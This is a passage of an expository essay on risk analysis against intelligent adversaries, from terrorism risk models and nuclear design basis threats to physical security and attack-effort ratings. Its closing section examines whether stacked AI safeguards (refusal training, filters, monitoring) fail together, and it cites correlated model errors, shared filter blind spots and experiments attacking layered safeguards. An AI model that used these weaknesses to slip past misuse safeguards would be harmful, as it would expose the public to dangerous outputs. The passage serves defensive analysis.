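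Suppose a group could use any of ten agents, nine of which would kill 100 people and one 10,000. Experts who can't tell which agent the group prefers give each a probability of 0.1. The expected toll of an attack is then

(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 10,000) = 1,090 deaths.

A group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and knows how, will kill 10,000. The experts' figures are also misleading about the defences. They imply that a drug that halved the deaths from the nine weaker agents would save 45 people per attack, but it would save nobody from this group, because the group would use the strongest agent.

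Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) compare the two ways of treating an attacker's decisions in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. They conclude that treating the decisions as chance can change the ranking of risks and may understate the risks, according to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*.

One of the committee's supporting arguments is weaker. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) imagine that experts assessing the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance would have given small probabilities to the choice of target, the World Trade Center, and of weapon, aircraft, then multiplied them and dismissed the risk as insignificant. But any single detailed scenario is improbable, and an analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios gets the total probability of an attack. Multiplying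 small probabilities misleads only if the analyst considers scenarios one at a time, or if the terrorists' choices are less random than the numbers imply.

DHS (2008) rejected the committee's main conclusion after reading a draft. It said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when giving their probabilities, and that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. That agreement is some reassurance about the modelling, but it doesn't show that either analysis predicted what terrorists would do.

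Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Ezell had co-written a note supporting the DHS response, and his co-authors in 2010 included Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, and Gerald Brown, one of its members, had each helped design a model that the committee proposed as an alternative.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and the risk analyst Tony Cox then replied to Ezell in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They start with an attacker who can read the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker may skip the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He chooses the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating, because the attacks at the top now have a probability of zero.

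Another attacker might be unsure what would work and try whatever the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be self-fulfilling, and a random one would predict the attacker's choice equally well because the attacker would follow that too.

*Danger Zone*, a recent overview from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, objects that such attackers would have to know how the defender assigned the probabilities. It adds that the argument would stop anyone from calculating probabilities at all. The first objection has some merit, since a government can try to keep its ranking secret. But in Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis.

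In that example, a group can carry out one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on different port cities. The group and the defender both initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can either protect one city strongly, reducing the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both less strongly, reducing the deaths to 200,000 in either city. The group cares only about success, so it picks the attack more likely to work.

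The simple forecast is that the group will choose B. Defending only B would then save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence would save 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should protect only B.

Now suppose the group can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it learns that B will succeed, and attacks B. With probability 0.4 it learns that B will fail and tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing for the people in the other city. Splitting the defence saves

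(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

The defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct given the defender's information. It was a mistake to conclude from them that the group would never choose A, because a group that could research B would choose A 40 per cent of the time.

Brown and Cox also consider a group that can research both attacks and picks A if both would work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

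| Defence | Group can research neither | Group can research B | Group can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, more weakly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If risk means deaths, they are wrong to say that the defender's risk is lowest when the group can research both. Their reason is that the group then calls off its attack 28 per cent of the time, but it calls off only attacks that would have failed. With no defence, the group kills 720,000 people on average when it can research both, compared with 600,000 when it has to guess.

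The simple forecast is still right when research can't change the group's choice. Suppose research can only change the group's estimate for B to 0.8 or 0.4 and its estimate for A to 0.25 or 0.35. Even the lower estimate for B is above the higher estimate for A, so the group attacks B whatever it learns, and the defender should protect B alone.

In this example the group ignores the defences, because they reduce deaths and it cares only about success. The simple forecast would do worse against a group that could see the defences and wanted to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protected only B, that group would attack A and kill 300,000 people on average, even without research. Splitting the defence would limit average deaths to 120,000.

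Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox invent a history in which 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B. A defender would naturally strengthen the protection against A. The attackers know something that the totals hide:

| | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
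| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. A looks easier only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the new protection pushed everyone towards B, and these success rates held, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent. (The elite rate for B rests on 11 attacks, so a real analyst would treat it with caution.)

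Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also doubted that experts forecast conflict well. Ezell had cited a US military forecasting system with a target of 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a crude model could come close to that target largely by predicting more of the recent past, while missing every new outbreak of conflict.

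### Where to spend the money

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a defender should divide a limited budget between sites, assuming that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. A defender facing chance should concentrate the budget on the sites where money has the greatest impact, while one facing a strategist should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever sites are worst off.

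Suppose a storm or an attack would do 100 units of damage at one site and 80 at another. Each £1 million spent on protection reduces the damage by 5 units at the first site or 10 at the second, and the defender has £7 million. A storm is equally likely to hit either site, while an attacker will choose the one where the damage would be greater.

| Spending at first and second site | Damage at first site | Damage at second site | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an attack |
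|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 and £7 million | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| £6 million and £1 million | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| In proportion to the original damage | 81 | 49 | 65 | 81 |

Money does twice as much good at the second site, so against storms it is best spent there. Against an attacker, money spent there would be wasted, because he would attack the first site instead. The defender does best by making the two sites equally unattractive, which in this case means spending most of the budget on the first site, where money achieves less. Golany and colleagues note that defenders commonly allocate money in proportion, which is not optimal against either hazard.

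### Working out what the attacker will do

The National Academies' review committee wanted analysts to derive the attacker's choices. The simplest proposal in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, its report's chapter on alternatives, keeps much of the event tree. At each point where the terrorists make a decision, the analyst works out which branch would do the most expected damage and assumes they take it. Events that the terrorists don't control keep their probabilities.

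The committee's version drops the stage that estimates how often attacks happen, so its result is damage per attack. That can help a government choose between two vaccines, but not between a vaccine and a flood barrier.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, add the defender's decisions. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the harm with the resources already in place. In their small example, three attacks would each do 10 units of damage. A defence that costs 2 reduces the damage from the second attack to 5 and from the third to 7, but leaves the first at 10. Another, which costs 3, reduces the damage from the three attacks to 6, 8 and 7 respectively. Experts who were confident that the second attack was coming would buy the cheaper defence. An attacker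 who saw it would use the first attack and still do 10 units of damage, or 9 after the emergency response. With the more expensive defence, the worst attack does 8 units, or 6.5 after the response.

DHS objected that such a model assumes terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, when the government's own models can't always predict this. Analysts would have to use the consequences that terrorists expect, but have little data on these expectations. HSToday's *Where Will They Strike Next* reports a related criticism by the researchers Bhashyam and Montibeller, who say current models wrongly assume that terrorists have stable preferences, seek only to maximise damage and judge their chances objectively.

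The committee conceded that Brown and colleagues' model is very conservative, but thought that good managers should plan for the worst attack. If terrorists aim for something other than the most damage, they will do no more damage than the model predicts, but the defender may have spent the budget guarding against an attack that nobody wanted to carry out.

Standard game theory requires each side to know what the other wants and believes. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for opponents who hide both. In their method, the defender models the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. The analyst draws plausible values for them, finds the attack that would serve the attacker best given those values, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of draws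 in which it is the attacker's best choice.

They use the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It gives a score of 100 to having no marshals and no successful hijacking, and 80 to having marshals and no successful hijacking, because marshals are costly. A successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. If h is the probability of an attempt, these values give an average score of

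80 − 8h with marshals, and 100 − 72h without.

Marshals are therefore worth having if h is above about 31 per cent.

To estimate h, the government has to consider whether the hijackers expect marshals. That depends on what the hijackers think the government expects them to do, and this reasoning could continue forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop where the government runs out of information and use a distribution there that favours no particular answer. They then test whether other assumptions would change the decision. The inputs are still guesses, but the probability of an attack now changes when the attackers' aims or beliefs change.

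Brown and Cox prefer a more cautious method, in which the defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what is known and chooses the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss. In the two-city example, that means splitting the defence, because the worst figure in the row for that choice is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending only B.

A defender using this method ignores how plausible each case is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the group can research B, and no chance that it can research both attacks. Defending only B then leads to about 61,000 expected deaths, and splitting the defence leads to about 120,000. Splitting is better only if the chance that the group can research B is above 62.5 per cent. A rough judgment about that chance is useful, even though it is a probability about an adversary.

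### Which uses of probability survive?

A fixed threat figure is a poor basis for ranking targets and protecting the highest-ranked first, because the ranking goes out of date as soon as the defender acts on it. The Combating Terrorism Center recommends calculating the expected loss for each action the defender could take, instead of a risk for each place. Brown and Cox do this in their two-city example, where they compare defences and allow the group's choice to vary.

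Probability remains useful for the parts of an attack that nobody chooses, such as whether a relief valve opens. Parnell and colleagues would also use it for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, though a vulnerability estimate applies only to a particular attacker and type of attack.

Defenders can also estimate the probability of an attack from past frequencies when many people attack in much the same way every month, as long as they check whether a new safeguard has changed the pattern.

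For rare attacks, a defender can often work backwards from the decision, as with the 31 per cent threshold for marshals. In the earlier plant example, an intruder who controlled both the control and safety systems caused one accident in every 100 attacks. If the company will tolerate one such accident in 100,000 years, its protection is good enough only if these attacks happen less than once in 1,000 years. Nobody can estimate that rate precisely, but a manager who is unwilling to assume attacks are that rare has enough information to add another safeguard.

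## What does security engineering use in place of failure probability?

Security engineers have to protect vaults and reactors even when analysts disagree about how often someone will attack them, so they usually leave that frequency out. They decide which attacker the system has to withstand, then work out whether guards would arrive in time or how much effort the attacker would need. Some of these calculations still use probabilities, but mostly for things the attacker doesn't choose, such as whether a working sensor detects him.

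### Naming the opponent

Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, which is a description of the attacker. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how a government should produce one. Officials gather intelligence on people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, and drop those who lack the means or the motive. They describe the rest by their numbers, weapons, tools, money, computer skills, inside help and willingness to die. The traits must be able to occur together in a real group, so officials shouldn't simply combine the worst trait of every group they know. Finally, they adjust the description for cost and for how cautious they want to be.

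Officials may not leave a capable group out of the stated threat on the grounds that a plant's present defences would stop it. If they did, the operator could later remove those defences, because nothing in the stated threat would require them. This rule avoids a problem Brown and Cox found in target rankings, which go out of date when the defender acts on them.

For the most dangerous sites, the regulator can describe the threat and let the operator design a system that defeats it. For less dangerous sites, the regulator can work from a simpler threat statement and give the operator a list of required measures.

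The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. Operators must defend against them "with high assurance", a standard with no stated probability. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to target. They may split into several groups, and an insider may disable alarms for them or join the attack. They have automatic weapons and explosives, and may also use a cyberattack or a vehicle bomb delivered by land or water. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers.

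It doesn't include an attack from the air either, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported when the NRC revised the rule. Under the IAEA guide, the government has the main responsibility for attackers beyond the stated threat, because an operator may not have the means to stop them. The stated threat therefore also determines how the operator and the government divide the work and the cost. A plant can meet its standard and still be vulnerable to an attack that officials decided was not the operator's responsibility.

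A stated threat can also go out of date. In the 1990s the American version consisted of three attackers and one insider who supplied information but didn't fight, and it had hardly changed since the 1970s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the conventional wisdom had been that the authorities would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The IAEA suggests reviewing the stated threat about every 12 to 18 months, with an extra review after any event that significantly changes the threat.

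Computer security has a similar rule. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, tells designers to decide on the threats before designing defences, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary.

### Assuming that the attacker has the plans

The designer also has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the defences. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on cryptography, held that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system." Smith (2012) traces the computer security principle of open design to both men. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explain that protection should depend on keys or passwords because these are easier to protect than a design. They are also easier to replace,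 since a company can change a stolen password in a minute but can't quickly change a design built into a million locks.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer judges the system against an attacker who has the plans, but does not have to publish them. Saltzer and Schroeder note that people used to military security often accept this test but oppose publication. Those people argue that a secret design makes an attack harder, and especially that it raises the attacker's risk of getting caught. The IAEA's advice to keep design basis threats confidential is compatible with the principle if the plant could also stop attackers who had read the document.

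The main argument for publishing a design is that outsiders may find flaws in it. The American government developed its current encryption standard, AES, in an open process. The National Security Agency, which resisted open designs for decades, now uses AES for classified information. But Schneider doubts that outsiders would examine most systems, because reviewers prefer those that are widely used or protect something important. A reviewer who finds a flaw may exploit it rather than report it.

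Whether a system's workings can be kept secret depends on who can get hold of it. An attacker can take apart a program sold to the public, but will find it much harder to examine the control software inside a nuclear weapon. Attackers can also learn secrets from repairs. Schneider reports that Microsoft typically saw a sharp rise in attacks just after it issued a patch, apparently because attackers studied the patch to find the hole and then attacked computers that hadn't been patched.

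### Detection, delay and response

Physical security engineers design a site so that sensors detect an intruder and barriers delay him until guards arrive. Suppose a saboteur wants to wreck equipment in a vault. He needs 10 seconds to cross the fence, 60 to get through a door and 240 to break into the vault. Each barrier has a sensor that may detect him as he starts on it, and the guards arrive 270 seconds after the first alarm.

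| First alarm | Time he still needs | Do guards arrive in time? | Chance that this sensor detects him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 310 seconds | Yes, with 40 seconds to spare | 0.5 |
| Door | 300 seconds | Yes, with 30 seconds to spare | 0.8 |
| Vault | 240 seconds | No, they are 30 seconds late | 0.9 |

The guards interrupt him unless he gets past both the fence sensor and the door sensor undetected. If the two sensors miss independently, the chance of interruption is

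1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9.

The door is the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The vault sensor is past that point, so it doesn't help stop the intruder, however good it is. A course module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows how to find the critical detection point by working backwards. It starts with a thief's last 10 seconds, when he climbs out over the fence, adds the 30 seconds he needs to reach the fence, and continues until the total exceeds the guards' response time. Guards have more time to stop a thief than a saboteur, because the thief also has to get out.

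Now suppose the saboteur knows how to avoid the fence sensor. The chance of interruption falls to 0.8, and by Kerckhoffs's principle the designer should rely on that figure. Keeping the sensor secret may raise the chance by up to 0.1, but only until someone reveals it.

This calculation still multiplies the sensors' miss rates, so it requires the sensors to be independent, as LOPA requires of its layers. An insider who switches off the alarm panel reduces the chance of interruption to zero. Delays are added instead, so the three barriers together hold the saboteur for 310 seconds, and a second identical door would add 60 more. Delay before the first alarm has no value, because an undetected intruder can work on the vault all night.

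Because the guards are either in time or late, a small change can greatly alter the chance of interruption. If a better tool gets the saboteur through the door in 25 seconds, he needs only 265 seconds from there, and an alarm at the door comes too late. The chance of interruption falls from 0.9 to 0.5, or to zero if he can also avoid the fence sensor. If the designer instead strengthens the vault so that it takes 280 seconds to open, the vault sensor gives timely warning, and the chance rises from 0.9 to 0.99, or to 0.98 against a saboteur who avoids the fence sensor.

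*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) made this kind of analysis simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator. The result applies to only one sequence of actions. But *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007) points out that a typical site has hundreds of paths to a target, and that an intruder can use force, deceit or stealth on each. Designers therefore have to look for the weakest path, much as a cautious defender against terrorism plans for the worst case.

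Guards who arrive in time must also defeat the attackers. If they arrive in time with probability 0.8 and then stop the attackers with probability 0.75, the system works 60 per cent of the time. The probability of stopping the attackers depends heavily on their number and weapons, which an analyst can take from the design basis threat.

### Strength measured as effort

The example's 240 seconds for the vault were invented, but manufacturers of real safes can get such figures from tests. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has its staff attack a sample safe with a specified set of tools. A TL-15 safe has to resist hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe has to last 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Higher classes add cutting torches, and the highest class adds explosives. Each rating applies only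 to the tools specified for its test. The testers count only the time they spend working on the safe, so a real burglary would probably take longer.

For passwords and ciphers, an engineer can sometimes calculate the effort without a test. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get around a safeguard its work factor, which the designer compares with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer trying a million a second, which they already considered realistic for industrial spies, would need less than half a second. With eight letters, the same computer would need about 58 hours.

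The calculation works only if the attacker has to try the possibilities one by one. An attacker can get past many computer safeguards without doing this, by finding a programming mistake or waiting for the hardware to fail. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it was very difficult to estimate reliably how long this takes, so they said the work factor applied only imperfectly to computers. Smith reports that security specialists now use the idea more widely, though they often can't compare the effort of different attacks. For example, an hour spent guessing an encryption key isn't equivalent to an hour spent scanning a network for a vulnerable server, even though both involve trial and error.

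#### From time to effort

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to build a general theory on effort. Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. This doesn't suit security, because even a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed using the attacker's effort in place of time. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

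R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it withstands an attack of effort e. If R(100 hours) = 0.9, for example, an attacker who spends 100 hours has a 10 per cent chance of getting in.

Effort here includes work done away from the target, such as practising on another copy of the system. It also includes bribes, which may take no time but are more likely to succeed the larger they are.

The approach also measures how strong a system is separately from how often people attack it. A bank and a school with identical computer systems have the same R(e), but attackers may spend far more effort on the bank. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach this year still has to estimate that effort.

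Attackers learn, which makes the mathematics harder. Engineers can often assume that a program's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already run. But when an attacker guesses passwords without repeating any, each failure makes the next guess more likely to succeed. If there are 100 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right, but after 90 failures the next has a 10 per cent chance. The attacker could also sell the list of failed guesses to someone else. Attackers may give up on a method that isn't working, or invent one that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start. Littlewood and colleagues therefore left the shape of the function open, called their work tentative, and asked for experiments.

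Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, used two experiments to study how to measure the effort and rewards of an attack. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists what effort might include, from the attacker's education to hours of work and computer time. These are hard to combine into one measure because there is no obvious way to equate a day of an expert's time with a day of a computer's.

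#### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, uses an agreed points scale to combine the different resources an attack requires into one score. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and give each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total is called the attack potential, and the successful attack with the lowest total limits the product's rating.

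On the scheme's general scale, an invented attack might score as follows when someone first discovers it, and again after someone publishes a program that carries it out:

| | When first discovered | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks | 2 | One day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
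| Access | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | | 4 |

An attack that scores 16 requires moderate attack potential (14 to 19 points), while one that scores 4 is in the lowest band (up to 9). The product hasn't changed, but it used to resist all but fairly capable attackers and now resists hardly any. The points are judgments rather than measurements, and a total of 16 doesn't mean four times as much work as a total of 4. But evaluators have to state their assumptions about the attacker to assign the points, so someone else can check whether those assumptions still hold.

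All these ratings become outdated as tools improve. The saboteur's better tool cut the door's delay from 60 seconds to 25, and a faster computer likewise cuts the time needed to guess a password. Ratings for software become outdated more abruptly than ratings for steel. Schneider notes that an attack may be expensive to design, but that its inventor can then package it so that almost anyone can launch it. Each burglar must still spend some minutes drilling into every TL-15 safe, while a published program can save all later attackers most of the work. For smart cards, Common Criteria evaluators therefore score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. AI developers who measure their safeguards in hours of attacker effort have the same reason to separate the two.

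### Removing the prize

A designer can avoid much of this measurement by leaving less for an attacker to take or misuse. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for a similar approach to plant safety after the Flixborough explosion of 1974, which killed 28 people. He summed it up as "What you don't have, can't leak." Engineers who practise inherent safety keep less of a dangerous substance or replace it, run processes under milder conditions, and make plants simpler so that less can go wrong. The chemical that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people was an intermediate product. The plant stored it in large tanks for convenience, although it could have used the chemical as fast as it made it.

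Kletz was thinking of accidents, but the method suits an adversary unusually well. An empty tank can't release gas whatever the attacker does, so the designer doesn't have to guess the attacker's route, skill or persistence. A relief valve, by comparison, helps only if the attack raises the pressure. Many research reactors have switched from highly enriched uranium, which a thief could use in a bomb, to fuel with lower enrichment. A successful theft would now do much less harm, even if the fences haven't changed.

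In computing, the nearest equivalent is least privilege, the rule that each program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Schneider's example is a spell checker, which needs to read only the user's document and a dictionary. In older versions of Unix, by contrast, the program that delivered mail could write to every file on the computer, so anyone who took it over could delete them all.

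The drawback is that the dangerous thing is often useful too. A hospital needs to keep patients' records, so it can't protect them by keeping none. Denying a spell checker access to a document would be safe, but the spell checker couldn't do its job. An AI developer who leaves dangerous chemistry out of a model's training data may face the same trade-off if medical researchers need that chemistry.

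### Recovery and deterrence

Some attacks matter less if the defender can undo them. Schneider sorts these attacks by what the attacker has damaged. If the attacker has altered files, the owner can restore a backup, unless the attacker could reach that too. If the attacker has stopped a service, the owner can remove the attacker and restart it, unless the service was controlling an aircraft or a reactor. A bank can stop payment on a fraudulent cheque.

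A leaked secret is harder to recover from. The owner of a stolen password can choose another, but an attacker who steals an encryption key can still read any old messages he has saved. An enemy who learns the size of an army can't be made to forget it. Likewise, closing someone's account doesn't take back the instructions an AI model has already given them for building a weapon.

An owner has to know about an attack to recover from it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. If the papers contain a military plan, the army can then change the plan. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this would work on computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record. Smith writes that logs have nevertheless become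 an essential part of every secure system.

Records can also deter attackers by helping to catch them. Schneider argues that cameras deter bank robbers more than the vault does. Suppose a burglar has a 20 per cent chance of stealing £100,000, so his expected gain is £20,000. If he has a 30 per cent chance of going to prison and would pay £50,000 to avoid it, his expected loss is £15,000, and the burglary is worth trying. If the vault stays the same but better cameras raise his chance of going to prison to 50 per cent, his expected loss rises to £25,000 and the burglary is no longer worth trying.

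This burglar is rational and expects the police to find him. The attackers in the American design basis threat are willing to die, so prison won't deter them. A foreign hacker may have little to fear either. American prosecutors charged a programmer over the Triton attack, but he worked at a Russian government institute. Deterrence works best against people who have something to lose and live where the police can reach them.

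### When extra layers do not help

Running copies of a computer service on separate machines protects it against breakdowns, but Schneider points out that an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, as a back door shared by all 13 root name servers would. If every copy holds the same secret, extra copies make a leak more likely, even when they fail independently. If each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is almost 5 per cent.

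He therefore wants an attacker to have to defeat every layer, and each layer to have different weaknesses. A cash machine asks for a card and a PIN, and a pickpocket who gets the card probably won't know the PIN. But the customer has both, and a kidnapper can force the customer to give them up. Schneider says that designers have no scientific way to tell which similarities between layers an attacker could exploit, and have to rely on experience and judgment. Frei's tests of pairs of security products show that measurement can help, at least with attacks that testers already know.

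Johnston (2010), in *Layered Security*, is more concerned with how layers affect the managers responsible for them. Johnston tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory, and at least two dozen times saw a manager dismiss a simple, successful attack and a cheap fix for it, saying that the site had other layers. Some of these sites were nuclear. This is one person's experience, and a manager could be right to spend the money elsewhere, but Johnston objects that these managers refused the fix before finding out whether the other layers would stop the same attack.

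Security layers often don't back each other up, because they serve different purposes. Many government sites have a fence to keep out strangers and tamper-evident seals to show whether staff have opened a container. The fence is no backup if staff defeat the seals, because staff come in through the gate. Other layers look unrelated but share a weakness. A guard who takes a bribe to cut the electricity for a few minutes could disable every electronic layer on the site.

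A site can also spread its money and attention over so many layers that none of them is good enough to work. Guards may stop challenging strangers because they assume another layer will catch any intruder.

Johnston still recommends layers in some situations, such as a new application that the defenders don't yet understand well. Several layers may give them time to study the problem and see how each layer performs.

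## Do stacked AI safeguards fail independently against misusers?

Developers usually protect a deployed model with refusal training, an input filter, an output filter and account monitoring. The filters are often smaller language models. The input filter can block a request before the main model answers, and the output filter can block the answer before the user gets it. Monitoring covers many requests, so the developer can slow down or ban a user. According to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic was using filters this way by mid-2025, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had announced similar plans.

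### What the layers share

The same company usually builds or chooses all four layers, often from similar parts.

A filter from the same model family as the main model has probably learned from much of the same text and may misread the same requests. Filters can also share gaps in their training data. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several filters on misinformation requests in different languages. One filter flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often more than 30 per cent in other languages. An output filter trained on the same mix of languages would probably have the same gap.

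The layers may also share a definition of what is dangerous. Developers can write safety rules in plain language and use a model to generate training examples from them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) credits this method with making filters more robust. But if the same rules guide both filters and the refusal training, none of the three layers covers a danger that the rules omit. Many of the misinformation requests fit none of the filters' harm categories, and the filters passed a large share of them as safe.

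Account monitoring can depend on the filters too. Monitoring that counts blocked requests will detect someone who fails repeatedly but not someone whose first request gets past every filter. Some systems also let users see which layer blocked a request. This gives an attacker feedback on each layer separately, as the clicking dials did for Simon's burglar.

### What are four layers worth?

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, try to put a value on each layer. Their four layers are the model's own training, the input and output filters, access controls, and a design that keeps untrusted documents away from the model that can take actions. The detection rates are invented for illustration. For one type of attack, they assume that the model stops 60 per cent of attempts, the input filter 70 per cent and the output filter 50 per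 cent. The share that gets through is then

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06,

compared with 0.4 for the model alone. Other attacks meet only one working layer. A request for documents that the user has no right to see gets past the model and both filters every time in their example, and only access control stops it.

These figures assume independence. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail, for instance when a judge model comes from the same family as the model it checks, but they don't calculate the effect. Suppose that 15 per cent of attacks fall into a blind spot shared by the two filters, and that the filters otherwise fail independently and keep the same average detection rates. The share of attacks that gets through rises from 6 to about 8.5 per cent, but an attacker who finds the blind spot gets through 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as with no filters.

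### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many filters are language models, so they may fail together if different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. For another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim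 and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

This is only indirect evidence about filters. A filter either passes or blocks a request, so two filters that wrongly pass the same request always agree. A defender needs to know how often both filters are wrong on the same request, which this measure leaves out.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer:

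(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models overlapped more in their mistakes, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A filter that resembles the main model might be too lenient in the same way, though these judges were marking exam answers, not looking for harm.

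A later comparison gives more striking numbers, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes. But some of this correlation would appear even between forecasters with nothing in common. For example, if two strangers both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, their errors on each coin toss will be identical.

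### Attacks on whole stacks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023 and attacked it with 100 harmful requests, repeating the experiment three times. Without safeguards, 74 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A separate filter that checked both requests and answers cut this to 3 per cent, while each of the other six safeguards alone left it between 65 and 75 per cent. With all seven in place, 2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so nearly all the protection came from the filter.

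The six weaker layers are more informative about stacking:

| Six weaker layers | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Share of requests that beat every layer when attacked separately | 47% |
| Measured when attacking the six together | 57% |
| Strongest of the six alone | 65% |

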